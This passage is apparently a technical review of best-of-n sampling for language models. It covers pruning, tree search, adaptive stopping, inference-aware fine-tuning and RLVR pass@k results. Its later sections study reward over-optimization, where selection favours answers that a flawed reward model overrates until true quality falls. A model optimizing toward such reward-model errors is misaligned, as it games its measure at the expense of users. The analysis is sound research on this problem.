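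Rejecting candidates only when memory runs out would save little compute in best-of-128, because a GPU that can hold 120 complete answers would hardly ever need to reject any of 128. A developer could instead reject at fixed points. With 500-token answers, stopping half of the candidates at token 125 and half of the rest at token 250 would reduce 64,000 tokens to 32,000. The reward stays the same only if the answer that would have won survives both cuts. In one example with 1,000 answers, rejecting every answer that scored below the eventual winner at token 256 would have saved 85.5% of the tokens, but setting that threshold requires knowing the winner's early score in advance.

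Researchers disagree about how often the winner would survive early pruning. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *TreeBoN* that reward models give erratic scores to partial answers because they learn from complete ones. They found little correlation between scores a third of the way through and final scores, even when the answer was cut at the end of a sentence or clause. Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation, though their published example was scored at token 256, which is late for many answers. A developer can settle this for a particular reward model with little compute by scoring a few hundred finished answers at several points.

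### Selecting piece by piece

Early rejection only discards weak openings, whereas TreeBoN also branches from the strong ones. It generates several openings, keeps the best, writes several continuations of each, and repeats this until the answers are complete. Branches from the same opening share its cached results, which saves more work. Qiu and colleagues report win rates of around 60% against ordinary best-of-n with the same compute, and up to 65% on TutorEval, a set of questions about textbooks. With 6.3% of the compute, TreeBoN won 55% of comparisons.

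A saving of that size would reduce the compute for best-of-128 to that of generating eight complete answers. But TreeBoN scores partial answers with the implicit rewards of a DPO model, which must be trained first. If that model is a fine-tuned version of the one being served, the developer could serve it instead and generate only one answer per prompt.

Other versions of the idea divide the answer differently. Cascade reward sampling, which Qiu and colleagues also describe, builds an answer from short, complete segments and redraws a segment until its reward is acceptable. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the number of candidates from block to block, whereas earlier tree methods keep it constant.

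*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes a strong theoretical case for selecting in pieces, assuming that sequences consist of independent symbols whose rewards add up. To raise the average reward per symbol by a fixed amount, selecting among whole sequences requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with length, while the number required for selecting symbol by symbol doesn't depend on length.

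Suppose an answer has ten sentences with independent, normally distributed scores. Choosing the best of four versions of each sentence raises the average sentence score by 1.03 standard deviations of a single sentence's score, and requires generating as much text as four complete answers. Choosing among complete answers would take about 1,000 of them to reach the same average, because good and bad sentences mostly cancel out within each answer. The actual advantage is smaller because real sentences depend on one another, and a good opening can lead to a bad conclusion.

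### Choosing by agreement

*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ST-BoN, a method that needs no reward model. It generates all n answers until no two are identical, which can take fewer than 20 tokens, and then continues each for 20 more. After each of those 20 tokens, it computes a number for every partial answer from the model's internal activations and picks the answer whose number is closest to the others'. It then completes the answer picked most often and drops the rest.

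ST-BoN finishes only one answer, so the savings are large. With ten or more samples, it cut peak memory (excluding the model's weights) by over 90%. It also cut waiting time by about half. In one published case, the answers diverged at token 18 and the full answer had 359 tokens. At those lengths, ST-BoN with five samples would generate about 28% as many tokens as ordinary best-of-5. If 128 samples diverged equally early, the figure would be 11%, but 8,128 pairs of answers would have to differ instead of ten, so the comparison would probably start later.

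ST-BoN was at least as accurate as full best-of-n on three of four reasoning benchmarks once n reached ten. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was slightly less accurate, especially compared with selection by a reward model trained for mathematics. On everyday instructions, it did better than selection by the reward model ArmoRM, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

ST-BoN, however, looks for the most typical answer, whereas the best-of-n described in the other sections picks the one with the highest reward. That makes sense for problems with one right answer, where agreement is evidence of correctness. For open-ended requests, a larger n would make the chosen answer more reliably typical but wouldn't move it towards the top of the reward distribution. Wang and colleagues tested n from 3 to 50 and measured accuracy and win rates rather than the reward lost, so their results don't show that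 ST-BoN could replace best-of-128.

### Stopping when the best answer is good enough

A fixed n wastes samples when an excellent answer turns up early. If the best answer so far is at reward quantile q, one more sample raises the quantile by (1 − q)²/2 on average. The best policy is to keep sampling while this expected gain exceeds the cost of a sample, which means stopping at the first answer above a fixed quantile. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem, in which each box costs something to open.

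The rule has a simple limit, which Jacobson and colleagues derive. Stopping at the first answer above quantile q takes 1/(1 − q) samples on average and returns an average quantile of (1 + q)/2. Matching best-of-n's average of n/(n + 1) therefore takes (n + 1)/2 samples, and the saving is

1/2 − 1/(2n)

Stopping early can match the average reward quantile of best-of-128 with 64.5 samples on average, 49.6% fewer than 128. No stopping rule can do this with fewer samples on average, even if it knows the reward distribution exactly. But the samples have to be drawn one at a time, so if each takes five seconds, the user waits more than five minutes on average.

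In practice the reward distribution is unknown and differs between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate its upper tail from the samples drawn so far and stop when the best answer passes a cautious threshold. They target the 99th percentile of reward, so the results are relevant to n of around 100. In tests with four language models and two reward models, their method matched the quality of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer samples, and the savings were larger for stricter targets. With equal average budgets, their method's answer had the higher reward in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings.

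*BEACON* reports larger savings, but with some loss of quality. Its method assumes normally distributed rewards, updates its estimates of their mean and spread after each sample, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies drawing another sample. The table compares it with best-of-32 on AlpacaEval 2, using the same reward model.

| Model | Best-of-32 win rate | BEACON win rate | BEACON's average samples |
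|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

The average standardized reward fell by 0.06 to 0.08. Savings above one half don't contradict the limit, because BEACON gives up some reward and can stop early on prompts where all the answers score about the same. The table doesn't compare BEACON with a smaller fixed n, such as best-of-8, which would also use a quarter of the samples and lose some quality, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the stopping rule. The experiments used at most 32 samples per prompt.

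Another approach sets n before sampling, based on the question's estimated difficulty. If one attempt is correct with probability p, n attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of a correct answer, a question with p = 0.5 needs 4 attempts and one with p = 0.05 needs 45. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that this works only if the estimate of p is calibrated. With a process reward model's raw scores, nearly every question got a similar number of attempts and accuracy was flat. After calibration, accuracy rose steadily with the average number of attempts.

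### Two batches instead of one

The newest results, from November 2026, include waiting time in the calculation. Jacobson and colleagues draw one batch in parallel, look at its best reward and at how long it took, and then decide whether to draw a second. A slow first batch suggests a busy server, so the method demands a larger expected improvement before continuing. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, a second batch of N answers raises the quantile on average by

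N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

Drawing another 64 samples after the first 64 would raise the best answer by 3.5 percentile points on average if the best so far is at the 95th percentile, but by only 0.3 points if it is at the 99th.

The researchers simulated this policy with stored rewards for 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. The table shows how much it saved compared with best-of-40 at the same average quantile. The savings include both the number of generations and the waiting time, which is converted into generations at a chosen rate.

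| Price of one second's wait | Time independent of batch size | Time partly dependent | Time proportional to batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 generations | 0.5% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| 100 generations | 0.0% | 2.6% | 28.2% |

If large batches take no longer than small ones and delay matters a lot, one large batch is already the right choice and adaptation saves nothing. The large savings appear when a full server has to process the samples one after another. The table also assumes that the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's, which favours the method.

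Even when waiting carries no penalty, the saving of 10.1% is far below the theoretical limit of 48.75% for n = 40. About 60% of the shortfall comes from restricting the method to two batches, since even a two-batch version that knew the exact quantile of the best answer saved only 25.0%. The rest comes from having to estimate that quantile. In simulations with batches of up to 320 answers, the savings generally held steady or grew at larger budgets, so it is reasonable to expect a modest saving at n = 128.

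### Cheaper selection and the break-even point

Adaptive stopping has the best evidence of any method for saving compute near n = 128, but it can at most halve the number of samples. Generating a best-of-128 answer would still take more than 60 times as much compute as generating a single answer. Training on all 128 samples for each of 20,000 prompts would then save more compute than it uses after about 161,000 queries, rather than 81,000 without adaptive stopping.

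A tree search that matched best-of-128 with the compute of eight answers would change the comparison more, raising the break-even point for the same training plan to 73P, or about 1.5 million queries. But a developer who fine-tunes only on winners could use the same search to produce the training data. Each prompt would then take the compute of eight answers for sampling and three for the training step, and each served query would save the compute of seven, so training would break even after only about 1.6P queries.

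## Fine-tuning a model that will still be sampled n times

The break-even calculations assume that the trained model replaces best-of-n, but a developer can also train the model and then draw n samples from it for every query. The model that gives the best single answers isn't always the best one for best-of-n. WebGPT gave an early hint of this: best-of-n with the PPO model did little better than best-of-n without PPO.

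### Why better single answers can leave less to select from

Suppose every problem in a mathematics test yields to exactly one of two methods, and the model can't tell which from the wording. The first method works on 60% of the problems and the second on the other 40%. Each sample uses one method, and a checker recognizes any correct answer. If the model chooses the first method with probability q, the share of problems it solves within n samples is

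1 − 0.6 · (1 − q)ⁿ − 0.4 · qⁿ

| How often the model uses the first method | 1 sample | 4 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% of the time | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| 53% of the time | 51% | 94% | 100% |

Training for single answers pushes the model towards always using the first method (the top row), because every use of the second lowers its average accuracy. All 128 samples then use the same method, so selection adds nothing. With four samples, it is best to use the first method 53% of the time, which lowers single-sample accuracy by nine points but raises accuracy at n = 4 by 34 points. With 128 samples, using the second method a tenth of the time is enough.

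Graded scores behave similarly. Suppose the original model's scores follow a normal distribution, and training raises their average by one standard deviation but halves their spread. With four samples, the trained model's best answer averages 1.51 standard deviations above the original average, compared with 1.03 for the original model. With 128 samples, the trained model's best answer averages 2.30 and the original model's 2.59. The original model's best answer starts to score higher on average at about n = 28.

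### Placing the loss on the selected answer

In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) train a model to maximize the average reward of the answer that best-of-n selects. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of a random sample. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups this method with BOND, but BOND has nearly the opposite aim, since it trains a model so that one sample is enough.

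The obstacle is the maximum. A small change in the samples' scores either leaves the winner the same or replaces it with a different answer, so training has no smooth slope to follow. Chow and colleagues avoid this by working with the distribution of winners. They use the approximation that Gui and colleagues derived,

π_n(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(λ · Q(y))

where Q(y) is now the quantile of y among the current model's own answers, not the reference model's. The constant λ gives this distribution the KL divergence of best-of-n, which makes it about n + 1 when n is large. The formula changes smoothly with the model's weights, so ordinary gradient methods work.

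The supervised version raises the log-probability of expert answers under this distribution:

log π(y) + λ · Q(y) − log Z

Z is the normalizer. The model can improve by producing the expert answer more often, or by changing its other samples so that the expert answer outranks more of them. The gradient compares the expert answers with the current best-of-n winners and is zero when their distributions match. Ordinary fine-tuning continues until single samples match the expert answers.

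The reinforcement learning version selects answers with a verifier, a reward model that estimates whether an answer is correct, but uses a separate score for the true reward. The model can therefore learn to work around the verifier's mistakes. If the selected answer earns more true reward than average, training raises its probability and lowers the probability of answers the verifier would have ranked above it, since they could be selected instead in a later batch. If the selected answer earns less than average, both changes reverse.

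The mathematics is simplest when answers are right or wrong and the checker makes no mistakes. The derivative of the success probability, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with respect to the single-sample success rate p is

n · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Inference-aware training is then ordinary reinforcement learning with this weight on each problem. At n = 32, the weight is about 23 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, 6.5 at 5% and 0.03 at 20%. Training therefore shifts toward problems the model rarely solves, where the gradient is noisy because it depends on a few correct samples.

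Chow and colleagues give two gradient formulas, one using both correct and incorrect samples and the other using only correct ones. The first formula, as printed, adds the term for incorrect samples, while the paper's pseudocode subtracts it. Subtracting the term fits their description of moving probability away from mistakes, but it gives hard problems even more weight than the exact gradient does.

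### Results on mathematics and code

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on MATH problems and short programming tasks. They used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only for testing. The table shows pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, which is the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

| Test | Before training | Best inference-aware method |
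|---|---|---|
| MATH, single answer | 22% | 26% |
| MATH, best-of-32 with a learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8% and slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH, as the two-method example would suggest. With the learned verifier, however, selecting from 32 samples added about 4.8 points both before and after training, so training improved the samples without making selection more useful.

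The rows also come from different models. The method that did best with the learned verifier hardly changed pass@32, and methods trained on true correctness gained much less when the learned verifier chose the answers. A developer therefore has to know in advance which verifier will be used. With 16 training samples per problem instead of 32, the inference-aware models reached a pass@32 of only 58% to 60%, no better than the original model.

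### InfAlign

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, apply the same idea to dialogue and summaries, where answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong. Their goal is to maximize the win rate of the trained model's best-of-n answers over the reference model's best-of-n answers, with a KL penalty on the trained model. They prove that some transformed reward always turns this into an ordinary RLHF problem. Their practical method has three steps:

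1. Draw 100 reference answers to each training prompt and replace every raw score with its estimated reward quantile u.
2. Transform the quantile for the planned procedure. For best-of-4, the new reward is e^(10u).
3. Run ordinary RLHF, here with PPO, on the new reward.

The first step, calibration, makes the problem the same for every prompt and reward model, so a developer can find a good transformation once by simulation and reuse it.

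The best transformation Φ rises at the rate

Φ′(u) = n² · F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ · uⁿ⁻¹

where F(u) is the share of the trained model's answers below quantile u. Improving one sample slightly matters only if it beats the other n − 1 samples in its batch and is close to the opponent's best answer, and both conditions are rare at low quantiles. F depends on the trained model, so the researchers solve for Φ by repeated substitution. For best-of-4, e^(10u) is almost as good as the exact solution. It makes a rise from the 90% to the 100% quantile worth about 55 times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

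A model that wins fewer single-answer comparisons can still win more under best-of-n. A model that perfectly distils best-of-4 beats the reference model 80% of the time, whether each gives one answer or both use best-of-4. A second model, which gives answers from the reference model's top tenth 55% of the time and leaves the rest in their original proportions, has almost the same KL divergence from the reference model (0.63 nats against 0.64). It beats the reference model in only 72.5% of single-answer comparisons, but in 85.5% when both use best-of-4. It produces more mediocre answers than the distilled model, but selection discards most of them.

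Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2 models, with a larger model as the judge. It raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and up to 8% on summarization, compared with the best of several baselines that included BOND, BoNBoN and ordinary PPO. They also trained models to improve the worst of n answers, which matters when an attacker repeats a harmful request until the model complies. For this they used the transformation −e^(−10u), which emphasizes low values of u. Win rates on harmlessness rose by up to 5%.

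These are the largest gains, not averages, and they come from a judge that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The exponential also magnifies calibration errors. With 100 reference answers, an estimate near the 90% quantile has a standard error of 0.03, and an error of that size changes the transformed reward by about a third. The transformation for best-of-4 also beat the baselines at n = 2 and n = 32, so the developer doesn't need to know n exactly.

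### Reinforcement learning and checkable answers

Mathematics and programming offer the clearest test of whether training makes a model's samples worse to select from, because a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on such checks. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with the base models they were trained from, using Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 samples per problem.

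The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models matched and usually surpassed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, the researchers tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training. The table gives its results on held-out Omni-MATH problems.

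| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. A decline isn't inevitable, since three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested ended with a pass@256 level with the base model's or slightly above it.

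Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the base model's success. They read its solutions to the 25 grade-school problems it solved least often and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, which closed only part of the gap. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, including all 19 that its trained version solved. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones, a view often called "sharpening", and that training on a stronger model's solutions does add new ones.

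With a correct checker, best-of-n raises the success rate on every problem the base model can solve at all. So does the exponential tilt, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). A model that matched either distribution would never do worse than the base model at large k, so sharpening alone doesn't explain why the trained models fail on some problems the base model solves. Those failures must come from how real training runs depart from these target distributions.

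### Training that keeps or extends what the model can solve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to too much training on problems the model can already solve. Their argument uses the same weight as Chow and colleagues' method, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. RLVR commonly draws eight samples per problem. If even one is correct, the problem's estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%, so further training on it can barely raise pass@256 but still makes the model's answers less varied. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through the data instead of 5, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

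They also found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This training could only make wrong answers less likely, since it had no correct ones to reinforce.

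The full method, Bayesian boundary gating, weights each problem based on how much it could still add to pass@k and skips problems that would add almost nothing. The table compares its pass@256 with that of REINFORCE.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
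| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Boundary gating also raised pass@1 on every benchmark, for example from 24.4% to 37.1% on Minerva. The results are good evidence that training can improve single answers without making the model lose problems it could already solve. The evidence that training extends what the model can solve is weaker, because the only large gain of that kind is on AIME, where ten points is three problems.

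*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses on problems that the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of eight-sample batches contain no correct answer, so training seldom has a success to reinforce. The proposed remedy is to keep the trained model close to the base model on these problems and train normally on the rest.

Others argue that the starting point or the order of training matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only sharpened the model when applied after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on a curriculum. Another proposal, ProRL, uses much longer training on varied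 tasks and periodically resets the reference model.

### The dispute in 2026

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) asked whether the published crossings were statistically sound. Results at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that one curve crosses another. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one model showed a statistically significant crossing, and that result was narrow and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. However, some of these tests had little power. For ProRL, the chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size was only 21%.

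Answer length strongly affected the comparison. One base model hit the 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the RLVR model trained from it. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one model's training data. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

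| Model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Despite longer training, ProRL still fell behind the base model at large k. But the losses came from a small group of problems, and most hard problems became easier. On each of two AIME problems, the base model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts on one and none on the other. Yang traced the deficit at large k to the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. In controlled experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four GRPO runs fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, while a supervised fine-tuning run stayed ahead throughout.

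Researchers still disagree about what these results mean. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) argues that RLVR sharpens abilities the base model already has, and cites Karan and Du, who matched RLVR's performance by resampling from a base model without any training. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practitioners' account, describes a test in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but it had not tried ProRL's recipe and left open whether that could do better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* takes the middle position that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new abilities near the limit of what it can do.

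The middle position fits the evidence best, though these tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and can't settle the question for much larger training runs. For a developer with a reliable checker, the choice depends mostly on n. On Yang's competition problems, the two 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR models did better than their base model for up to about ten samples, and the base model led by only two points at 128.

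## Selecting with a reward model that makes mistakes

Most requests have no checker that can mark an answer right or wrong, so best-of-n usually depends on a learned reward model, which makes mistakes. Mistakes in the answer's favor are more common among selected answers, since an answer can score highest by being good or by being overrated. In a larger batch, the reward model tends to overrate the selected answer by more.

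### Random errors and overrated answers

Suppose the true quality of the reference model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of a high score comes from quality and half from error. The winner of best-of-128 has an average score of 3.67 but an average true quality of 1.83.

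Random error like this reduces the gain but never reverses it, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. Quality falls only if the errors cluster among the highest scores. The earlier reward model ranks answers correctly except for 1% that it places above all the others. Suppose this 1% is of average quality rather than bad.

| n | Score, random error | True quality, random error | True quality, 1% overrated |
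|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 0.72 |
| 512 | 4.30 | 2.15 | 0.02 |

In the last column, quality peaks at about n = 23 and falls almost back to the average by n = 512, when nearly every batch contains an overrated answer. Yet this reward model orders about 99% of random pairs correctly, compared with only 75% for the one with random error. Accuracy on typical pairs, the usual test of a reward model, is therefore a poor predictor of its performance at large n.

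### The first over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model defined true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

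Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average gold score is set at zero. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Random error in the proxy lowers a. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

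The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows slowly with n, so the gain declines slowly as n increases past the peak. If the peak came at n = 128, best-of-64 would have 99% of the peak gain, best-of-1,000 would have 94%, and the gain would disappear only at about 14 million samples. A plateau between 64 and 128 samples, like the one in the DPO dialogue experiment, could therefore be the top of such a curve.

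The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold for very small changes to the model.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Each PPO step changes the model that the previous step produced, and some of the change is unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods optimize. The methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. At first PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

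An explicit KL penalty raised PPO's proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising its gold score, so its effect was similar to stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger proxy reward models were more robust, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

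### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain in average reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response would suitably answer the current prompt. Mroueh also derived the K part of the limit. The other part means that optimization eventually exhausts the available information about which answers are better. Since K is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n, the useful n can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

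In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and n went up to 8,192. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed a straight line in √log M, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, which is too small a difference to tell the two formulas apart. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √log M predicted the peak gain significantly better. The pattern also held for the exponential tilt, and when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

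These experiments added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger datasets also had more varied comparisons. The theory explains why the true reward levels off, but not why it declines, because its proxy is the average true reward given the data, and optimizing that average can't lower the true reward. Optimizing a trained reward model doesn't come with that guarantee.

### Judging by average reward

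The theoretical dispute is about whether best-of-n makes the best possible use of an imperfect reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a method by its regret, which is how far its average true reward falls short of that of some good comparison model π*. They make two assumptions:

- The reward model has a small squared error, ε², averaged over the reference model's answers.
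- The reference model covers the comparison model's answers reasonably well. The measure of coverage, C, is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers from π*, and a small C means good coverage.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term falls with n because more samples make a good answer more likely to appear. The second rises because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to n. Balancing the two terms gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues constructed cases where no choice of n does better. The lowest regret any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, the two values are about 0.046 and 0.01, before constants.

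Best-of-n does reach the lower rate if both the maximum and the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) are modest. This stricter condition can easily fail. If scores are normally distributed, the exponential tilt that raises the average score by two standard deviations has a C of about 55, but the ratio has no upper bound. When answers are either right or wrong, however, the natural comparison model gives only right answers, in their original proportions. The ratio is then the same for every right answer, so the maximum equals the average and well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

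Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the maximum with a weighted random choice. Each answer gets the weight

max(0, (r(y) − t)/s)

The developer chooses s, and the algorithm sets the threshold t so that the average weight over the samples is 1. It then accepts each answer with probability proportional to its weight. For the four answers about floating ice, with scores of 1.9, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.8, setting s to 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5. The highest-scoring answer gets 70% of the probability, the second gets 30%, and the other two get none. The weight rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially, and s limits how much more likely any answer can become. Drawing more samples doesn't raise that limit, so the method's performance guarantee holds however large n becomes.

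The researchers compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
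| Llama, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, but many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned s for each case but fixed n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block point out that in most cases, best-of-n with a well-chosen n was more accurate than pessimism or needed fewer samples.

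### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block replace all three parts of this framework. They measure success by win rate against the reference model. Their measure of reward error, δ, is the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about the order of two random answers. Their coverage condition concerns the part of π* that exceeds M times the reference model's probability, which they call the excess mass at M. Up to constants, the shortfall in win rate is at most

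n · δ · log(1/δ) + excess mass at M = n/log(1/δ)

They also proved that no method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can do much worse by this standard.

The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other average reward. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a proof that scores 100 points and every other answer scores between 0 and 1. A method that always returns the best of the other answers has a win rate of 99.99%, so finding the proof would add less than 0.01 percentage points. But its average reward is at most 1 point out of a possible 100. Best-of-n needs tens of thousands of samples to find the proof reliably, and with that many samples even rare errors in the reward model are likely to determine which answer is selected. Sriraman and Block explain that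 the earlier negative result depends on rare, high-reward answers like this proof, which hardly affect win rate.

The measures of reward error also differ. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, so a reward model can have a large squared error and still order every pair correctly. It can also have a small squared error and order many pairs wrongly, if many answers have nearly equal true rewards. For right-or-wrong answers, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

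Win rate seems the better objective for ordinary chat, where developers learn only which answer people prefer. It is less suited to tasks with rare, serious failures, because a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

Neither guarantee is much use at n = 128 with today's reward models. To keep the reward-error term below 0.1, again ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues' bound requires a typical error below 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sriraman and Block's requires a reward model that misorders fewer than about one pair in 12,000. The reward model in the RRHF experiments disagreed with the dataset's labels on 32% of pairs, although some of those disagreements probably came from label noise. The bounds describe worst cases, so best-of-128 can work well even when the reward model doesn't meet these thresholds.

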